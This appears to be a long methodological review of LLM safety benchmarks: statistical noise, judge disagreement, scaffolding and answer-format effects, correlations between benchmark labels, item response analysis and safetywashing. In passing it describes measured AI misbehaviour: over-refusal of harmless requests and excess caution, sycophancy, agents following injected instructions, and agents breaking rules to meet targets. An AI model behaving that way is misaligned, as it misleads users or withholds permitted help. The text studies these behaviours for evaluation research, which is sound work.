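Safety results would be noisy even with a perfect judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the choice of prompts, the attack software and the scoring all add noise. Common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use a subset of them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If 20 of 40 succeed, it runs from 34% to 66%. Both intervals assume that future prompts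 will resemble those in the test, which is optimistic.

Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on Llama 3.1 8B while varying small software details, such as the template that formats the conversation or the model's numerical precision. Every version was a reasonable way to run the same test, but the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

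Beyer and colleagues also compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.27 million replies. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models, even though some of the models were versions of the same Mistral 7B. This kind of error reversed the ranking of models X and Y in the example above. They recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

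A small test can still detect a large effect. An attack that succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts is clearly effective, even if its exact success rate is uncertain. Noise in a small test matters most when a developer compares two similar models or when a score is close to a threshold.

### Agent set-ups

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same school-mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how long it allowed answers to be. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes how the episode prompted a much larger study.

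Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks and registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance. BBQ tests social bias, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse the right requests. The fourth benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Each model answered the questions directly and in three agent set-ups:

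- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- In the critic set-up, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The study collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a provider had supplied in place of Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the share of safe answers and the change in percentage points:

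| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

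The average effects of ReAct and the critic fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. But averages are of little use in deciding whether to release a particular model. With a pass mark of 70%, which is close to several of the scores, the critic would move GPT-5.2 and Mistral from pass to fail and Llama from fail to pass. Map-reduce would move four of the six models from pass to fail.

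Map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but individual models changed much more. Claude's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Much of the loss from map-reduce may come from a fault in the test. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options before the model worked on the parts. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama. The repair also changed the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the missing options.

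Instructions alone can lower a score too. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras told six models to review their answers rigorously for bias, and the accuracy of all six on BBQ, a bias benchmark, fell by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Much of the loss came from questions whose text contained the answer, where the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had become too cautious, but a reader who saw only the lower scores could easily think they had become more prejudiced.

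Asking the same questions without answer options also changed the results. Gringras compared the two formats on five models:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (non-sycophantic answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in the multiple-choice version and Claude had the best in the open-ended one. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and judge. They also suggest that tests may correlate partly because they share a format.

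Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it tested. If Claude is left out, the average loss caused by map-reduce falls to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

### Choices in the analysis

Researchers can also get different results from the same answers. Gringras repeated the main analysis in 18 ways, varying which benchmarks and models were included and whether unreadable answers counted as unsafe. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18. A wider set of 384 analyses varied nine choices. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it, and the drop was significant in 233.

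The critic's effect was much less stable. It slightly but significantly lowered safety in the main analysis, but significantly improved it in 74% of the wider set of analyses. A researcher who ran only one analysis could have reported either result in good faith.

The choice of judge mattered even more for some secondary findings. Gringras first detected refusals with keyword rules, then returned to the language-model judge specified in the registered plan. The two methods agreed only modestly on 11,622 replies, with a kappa of 0.35. The keyword rules would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five secondary findings. On one measure, they showed DeepSeek losing 14.2 points, while the language-model judge showed it gaining 3.6.

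A preregistered judge can still be inaccurate. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an effect that appeared with its preregistered scoring method but disappeared when the researchers scored the agents against the true outcomes.

Gringras's BBQ scores changed between versions. The first account gave 83.0% in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form, a gap of 16.2 points. The October 2026 version of the paper gives 94.3% for multiple choice and the same open-ended score, a gap of 4.8 points.

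## Do safety benchmarks with the same label rank models alike?

Safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. When Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks that shared a label of refusal, bias or safety detection often gave unrelated or even opposite rankings. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability labels than for safety labels. Some of this gap may exist because the benchmarks measure different properties, since "bias" covers several, but some of it probably comes from differences in how questions are posed and answers are scored.

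### How the benchmarks got their labels

Desai and colleagues drew their benchmarks mainly from SafetyPrompts, a review of safety datasets, and HELM, a large benchmark suite. They left out benchmarks that needed human graders or multi-turn conversations. The open models they tested had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and each model answered at most 1,000 items per benchmark.

Developers describe in their own words what their benchmarks measure. The researchers copied a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped similar phrases under one label, except where HELM already had a category. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" to both a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities".

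They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range, so the rankings were mostly noise. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, and scores on them depended on whether models followed the answer format. On one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

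The remaining 48 benchmarks had these labels:

| Label | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solve a maths word problem | 8 | 28 |
| Knowledge | Answer a medical exam question | 5 | 10 |
| Comprehension | Answer a question about a story | 2 | 1 |
| Summarisation | Condense a news article | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal | Decline a harmful request | 10 | 45 |
| Bias | Avoid a stereotyped conclusion | 8 | 28 |
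| Over-refusal | Answer a harmless request that sounds harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Safety detection | Recognise a toxic comment | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe behaviour | Avoid flattering the user | 3 | 3 |
| Ethics | Judge whether an action is wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | Keep an email address secret | 2 | 1 |

The results for refusal and bias are based on many more comparisons than those for ethics or privacy. Some benchmarks also overlap. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, counts twice because the same answers give both an accuracy score and a bias score.

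### Agreement within a label

Model rankings on capability benchmarks with the same label were consistently correlated. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero. Older, weaker models don't explain the difference, because the gap in correlation between capability and safety labels was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

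Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For pairs of benchmarks, they measured ΔAUC, the improvement in predicting hidden answers when the two benchmarks have separate traits instead of a shared one. A larger value means the benchmarks have less in common.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
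| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating benchmarks with the same label as measures of separate traits helped nearly three times as much for safety labels as for capability labels. The three over-refusal benchmarks, however, had about as much in common as capability benchmarks did, perhaps because they all use harmless prompts and the same language model as judge.

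Capability benchmarks don't always agree either. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which retrieves benchmark items relevant to a chosen skill, found that some sets of items for the same skill ranked models very differently, sometimes in reverse. The differences were larger than small samples would explain.

### Agreement between labels

Agreement between benchmarks with the same label is good evidence that they measure a shared property only if benchmarks with different labels agree less. Capability benchmarks fail this test of discriminant validity. With summarisation excluded, pairs with different labels correlated as strongly on average as pairs with the same label. At the item level, a reasoning benchmark had slightly more in common with a knowledge benchmark (0.011) than with another reasoning benchmark (0.016). The models that do well on "reasoning" are largely the ones that do well on "knowledge",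 so the rankings give little reason to treat these as separate properties.

Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The difference averaged only 0.04 when the signs of the correlations were ignored.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are much easier to tell apart. Their rankings had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that declined more harmful requests tended to decline more harmless ones too. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 60% and 5%. X ranks higher on refusal and Y on over-refusal, but a single trait, readiness to refuse, could explain both results.

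The shared-trait formula can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, so the ΔAUC of 0.062 isn't proof that the two labels need separate traits. Desai and colleagues don't describe reversing the over-refusal scores to get round this. But readiness to refuse can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation would then be much closer to −1. Models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

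### Shared format or shared concept?

Two benchmarks may rank models alike because they share a format, which is one kind of method effect. Desai and colleagues tested for this among bias benchmarks that give separate scores for race and gender. If the scores mainly reflected racial bias and gender bias, BBQ's gender score should correlate more with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score.

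Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different groups on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks was at most 0.28. A general tendency towards prejudice could explain why race and gender scores agree within one benchmark, but it should also have produced agreement between benchmarks.

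Their other test covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal. For each pair of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, they predicted the correlation between the rankings from whether the pair shared a concept ($C_{ij} = 1$) and whether it shared a score format ($F_{ij} = 1$):

$$\rho_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}}\,C_{ij} + \beta_{\text{format}}\,F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Pairs that include the same benchmark aren't independent, so the researchers used a partial Mantel test, which judges significance by shuffling the benchmarks. The result depends on how one defines a format:

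| Definition of format | $\beta_{\text{format}}$ | $\beta_{\text{concept}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match of free text, or language-model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Language-model judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

A shared format predicts similar model rankings whether the benchmarks are divided into two formats or three, but a shared concept does so only with three. Desai and colleagues conclude that the use of a language-model judge predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does.

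This conclusion is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because concept and format almost coincide in these data. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do. Their published lists give these numbers of pairs:

| | Same format (judge or not) | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concept | 26 | 90 |

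Concept and format give the same prediction for 155 of the 190 benchmark pairs. All nine pairs with the same concept but different formats include the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests, and it correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. This one unusual benchmark therefore strongly influences the estimate for concept.

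How the formats are grouped also helps explain the change from 0.138 to −0.058. Under the three-way definition, a multiple-choice reasoning test and a free-text maths test share a concept but not a format, so any agreement between them counts towards concept. Under the two-way definition they also share a format, so the regression can attribute their agreement to format instead.

Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis after replacing the default judge on four benchmarks, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge. However, this check doesn't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of measuring refusal. That would require refusal benchmarks without a judge and capability benchmarks with one.

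Some experiments avoid this problem by changing the format of the same questions. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 360 gender questions from BBQ as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions. They queried each model ten times per version. In one item, a girl finds a maths class too easy and a boy fears failing it, and the question is who is bad at maths. Google's Gemma chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version, strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, and answered "the boy" to the open question.

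The question format substantially changed the results and reversed some rankings. Only three small models were tested, so it's unclear how often this would happen among leading ones. But format affects larger models too. In Gringras's experiment, the average share of non-sycophantic answers from five models was 19.6 points higher with open questions than with multiple choice, though the scoring method also changed.

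The scoring formula can matter even when the format and the answers stay the same. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

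$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.690$$

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results. If the score were instead the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

A benchmark may disagree with others under its label because it measures something else. Desai and colleagues check this with a relabelling statistic:

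$$T = \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with the proposed label} - \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with the current label}$$

For example, suppose a "bias" benchmark has correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 with two reasoning benchmarks, and 0.3 and −0.5 with two other bias benchmarks. Then $T$ is $0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15$. The formula uses absolute values because a strong negative correlation also indicates a relationship.

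For BBQ's accuracy score, $T$ was 0.15 in favour of "reasoning", with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally.

Suppose model A gets 20% of such questions wrong, half in the stereotyped direction and half in the other, while model B gets 10% wrong, all in the stereotyped direction. B is more accurate, but only B leans towards stereotypes. BBQ's separate bias score is designed to detect that lean, yet developers more often report accuracy. Desai and colleagues list eleven model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them, and for two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was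 the only bias benchmark result they reported.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a $T$ of 0.14 in favour of "knowledge", with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. It gives a model details such as a person's age, education, race and sex, and asks it to predict whether the person earns more than \$50,000 a year. It then compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group. A model that knows more about actual incomes may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score, which would explain the benchmark's negative correlation with knowledge. The score is a valid measure of demographic parity in the model's predictions, but a poor guide to whether the model would treat equally qualified people differently.

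The evidence for relabelling BBQ is somewhat stronger than for DecodingTrust-Fair, because the idea came from an earlier analysis of other data. Desai and colleagues chose the label "knowledge" for DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing strong correlations in their own results, so testing the label on the same results makes the finding look more certain than it is.

A more general weakness of the statistic is that if the benchmarks under a label hardly correlate with one another, almost any group with moderate correlations will look like a better fit. BBQ's result therefore shows that its accuracy score is closer to reasoning scores than to other bias scores, but not that it measures only reasoning. The statistic doesn't always favour a new label, however. For OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, $T$ was between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three capability labels tested.

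### Four benchmarks for AI agents

Li and colleagues made a smaller comparison of twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which can take actions as well as write text. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

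Kendall's W was 0.10 for the eleven models with results on all four benchmarks. With four rankings, that corresponds to an average correlation of $(4 \times 0.10 - 1)/3 = -0.20$. The lowest possible average is −0.33, so this is a poor result. But the conversion assumes that few models tie, and ten of the eleven had the same InjecAgent score, with no successful attacks in 50 attempts. Calculating Spearman correlations directly from the published scores gives:

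| | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | −0.32 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo | | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| InjecAgent | | | 0.50 |

These six correlations average −0.02. The standard correction for ties raises W to about 0.19, which is still below the average of 0.25 expected for unrelated rankings. Without InjecAgent, the average correlation is −0.22. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between any two benchmarks after correcting for the number of tests.

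These results provide little evidence about whether benchmarks with the same narrow label rank models alike. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same risk, and their correlation of −0.51 depends entirely on Grok 4.20, which failed one of 50 InjecAgent tests while the other ten models failed none.

The AgentDojo scores also need checking because they may be reversed. In the published scores, every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on AgentDojo and failed on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result genuine because, they argue, very capable agents follow all the instructions they find, including an attacker's, but that doesn't explain the perfect InjecAgent scores. Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as 1 minus its security score. If the security score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have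 reversed the ranking. Flipping the AgentDojo ranking makes all six correlations positive, with an average of 0.46. The published scores don't prove an error, but the conclusion that the benchmarks disagree depends heavily on the direction of this one scale.

Wang and colleagues found weak agreement in a larger comparison that doesn't depend on AgentDojo. Across 18 models, the median correlation between scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but the second-worst on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks.

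### Could weak correlation be correct?

Wang and colleagues expected their benchmarks to disagree, because recognising danger, resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different behaviours. Desai and colleagues likewise don't take weak correlations as evidence that safety benchmarks are badly made. Many safety concepts may have several parts that are not necessarily correlated.

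Some bias benchmarks even reward different behaviour. DiscrimEval measures how much a model's decisions change with a person's race or gender, and smaller changes are better. Another measures "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model that ignored group membership would do well on the first and badly on the second. Desai and colleagues ran the difference awareness benchmark with instructions not to consider protected characteristics, which may have made its results harder to interpret.

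Benchmark developers often do little to help users spot such differences. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that developers stated which risks a benchmark leaves out in only 34% of cases. They also found that developers often treat substitute measures, such as refusal rates, as if they were real-world outcomes.

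If benchmarks disagree because they test different parts of a concept, benchmarks that test the same part should agree. AgentHarm and a jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their adjusted correlation of 0.72 is some evidence for this. But the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests used judges from OpenAI, so some of the correlation may come from the shared method.

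The race and gender results are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because narrowing "bias" to "gender bias" didn't make different benchmarks agree. The relevant parts might instead be kinds of behaviour, such as making decisions about people or drawing conclusions from a short story. If so, the benchmarks need labels that name those behaviours, and developers shouldn't present a good score on one as evidence of low gender bias in general.

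Even if every benchmark is valid, a buyer can't replace one "bias" score with another and expect the same ranking of models. Averaging different safety scores may not fix this. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimate is based on only six models and is too uncertain to show whether the composite is useful.

Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability when they compared capability and safety labels. Capability benchmarks may agree mainly because stronger models do better on all of them, rather than because benchmark developers defined "reasoning" or "knowledge" more carefully. Adjusting for general ability could lower the correlations within capability labels and narrow the gap of 0.29.

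## How many properties lie behind safety scores, and is capability one of them?

Current safety scores reflect at least two separate properties. In a study of eight benchmarks, three factors best described the scores, and HarmBench by itself seems to measure more than one trait. Capability strongly predicts some safety scores but is only weakly related to others, and on a few benchmarks more capable models do worse. Where capability and safety scores correlate, capability may make models safer or only better at the test, or something else, such as a developer's training methods, may affect both.

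### The two-parameter model

The item response model that Desai and colleagues used assumes that all questions are equally good at telling models apart. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, drops this assumption. The probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

As before, $\theta_m$ is the model's level of the hidden trait and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The new parameter, the discrimination $a_j$, sets how steeply the chance of a safe response rises around $b_j$ as $\theta_m$ increases.

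Suppose two prompts both have a difficulty of 0, and models X and Y have trait levels of 1 and −1. On a prompt with a discrimination of 1, X responds safely 73% of the time and Y 27%. On a prompt with a discrimination of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single reply is much stronger evidence of which model is safer.

A steep item is useful only near its difficulty. Statisticians measure an item's usefulness at a given trait level by its Fisher information, $a_j^2 P(1-P)$. For a model at level 0, the steep prompt carries nine times as much information as the less steep one (2.25 against 0.25). For a very safe model at level 3, it carries only a fortieth as much (0.001 against 0.045), because the model is almost certain to pass it.

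*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports that the 2PL can still separate models near a benchmark's ceiling. On one set of hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This wider spread is mostly a change of scale. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, so the raw scores already show a clear difference. On all six benchmarks in the study, the 2PL ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97.

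Small panels also make discrimination hard to estimate. If an item happens to split the tested models perfectly, the best-fitting value of $a_j$ is infinite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divided its models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding a mild prior against extreme values raised this to 68%.

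### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight trait estimates. They then used factor analysis to find out how few hidden factors could reproduce the correlations among these estimates, using the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were:

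| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text similarity |
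| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89 with each other, but negatively with OR-Bench-Hard scores (−0.77 and −0.67, respectively). A model that refuses more readily scores higher on the first two and lower on the third. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

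Two of the groupings don't match the benchmarks' labels. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer falls in a group with a test of misconceptions and AdvBench in a group with a test about health.

The judges may be the reason, because the factors coincide with types of judge. All four benchmarks on the first factor use language models as judges, the two on the third are the only ones that use string matching, and the remaining two use other kinds of software. These data therefore can't show how much of each factor is a property of the models and how much is an effect of the scoring method. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would be a simple test. If AdvBench then correlated with HarmBench as strongly as SORRY-Bench does, "contextual harm" would look like an effect of string matching. The first factor has more support, because Desai and colleagues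 found the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests with a different set of benchmarks.

The number of factors is also uncertain. One common criterion favours three, but a variant of it favours two, and so does one criterion when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit a model with several traits directly to the items. They conclude only that there are at least two factors, and they warn that their factor names are summaries, not validated constructs. The second factor depends largely on the correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the third on the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

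Averages are misleading when benchmarks pull in opposite directions. The three correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.77 - 0.67}{3} \approx -0.18$$

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises this to 0.78, so the combined score then consistently measures one property, strictness. But a model would get the best possible score by refusing every request, including harmless ones.

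### Several traits within HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even one benchmark measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used published results from HELM Safety, a suite that includes four datasets on this subject. Models passed 92–94% of items on average in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, and they analysed results from 81 models on 398 of its 400 items. Of these, 199 "standard" items make a harmful request directly, 99 "contextual" items place one in a longer scenario, and 100 "copyright" items ask for protected text, such as song lyrics.

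They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several item response models to the rest and compared the models' log-loss on the hidden part. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the fitted model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would give about 0.63.

| Model | Traits | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
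| Equal discrimination (1PL) | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL plus a minimum pass rate for each item (3PL) | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, every item can reflect every trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| 2PL, one trait per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one trait per subject | 7 | 0.255 |

The gap between 0.470 and the figures below it exaggerates the case against a single trait. The 1PL is a special case of the 2PL, so the 2PL should fit the visible results at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. Stewart and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, between the best one-trait model (0.322) and the three-trait model (0.258). The three-trait model did better in all five random splits of the data. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual outcome of 72% under the one-trait model and 77% under the three-trait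 model.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. The traits behind standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song can't recite it, even if it complies with the request. When they removed the copyright items, separating standard from contextual items lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Without its copyright items, HarmBench is therefore much closer to measuring one trait, though it may still measure more than one.

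### Items that favour one developer

If HarmBench measured a single trait, two models with the same level of it should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever made them. When the chance depends on the developer, psychometricians call it differential item functioning. This is separate from one developer's models being safer overall, because the comparison is between models with equal trait estimates.

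Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait level and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. To allow for testing 398 items at once, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences and flagged an item only if its gap exceeded the largest gap in 95% of those datasets. They flagged 13 items. When they instead matched models separately on their standard, contextual and copyright traits, only one flag remained.

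To see how this can happen, suppose developer A's models pass 9 of 10 standard items and 5 of 10 copyright items, while developer B's models pass 7 of each. Both total 14, so matching on the total treats them as equal. A's models then seem unusually good at the standard items (90% against 70%) and unusually bad at the copyright items (50% against 70%). Matching on standard items alone compares A's models only with others that pass about 9 of 10, so the difference on those items disappears.

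As Stewart and colleagues point out, the missing flags don't prove that the developers' models behave alike. In the same example, A's models really are better at standard items, but the finer matching hides this difference by including it in the trait estimate. The absence of flags also depends on the strict threshold. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance, but 94 were flagged with overall matching and 50 with finer matching. Finer matching therefore removed only about half of these weaker signals.

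### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad test of how far safety benchmarks overlap with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the combination captured as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 71%. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark, always counting a higher safety score as better:

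| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Finding the stated answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
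| BBQ, answer not in the text | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Not knowing hazardous facts | −0.88 |

They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, and that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which ones do. For example, the two parts of BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlate with capability in opposite directions. Tests of robustness in image classifiers differ even more. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under the PGD attack correlated at −0.42.

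A safety score can also reflect capability because of how it is calculated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A scores 0.09 and B 0.24, because the Brier score also reflects accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure that isolates calibration.

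They call correlations below 0.40 low, but 26 models are too few to support such a sharp cutoff. An observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, and two of their capability tests correlated at 0.675 on average. So a safety test with a "low" correlation could still overlap with capability as much as an ordinary capability test does.

Ren and colleagues are right that developers can't use WMDP for safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, because a more capable model gets a worse score. But WMDP is still close to being a knowledge test with the sign reversed. Its scores have a correlation of −0.88 with capability, so capability predicts them as well as it would if the correlation were 0.88.

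Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability and look for safety properties that don't depend on capability. Reporting the correlation takes little effort. Aiming for a low one is riskier, because it would favor a benchmark that scored models at random over a good test of a property that capability improves. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

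The overlap between safety and capability scores also varies among more recent benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, found a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

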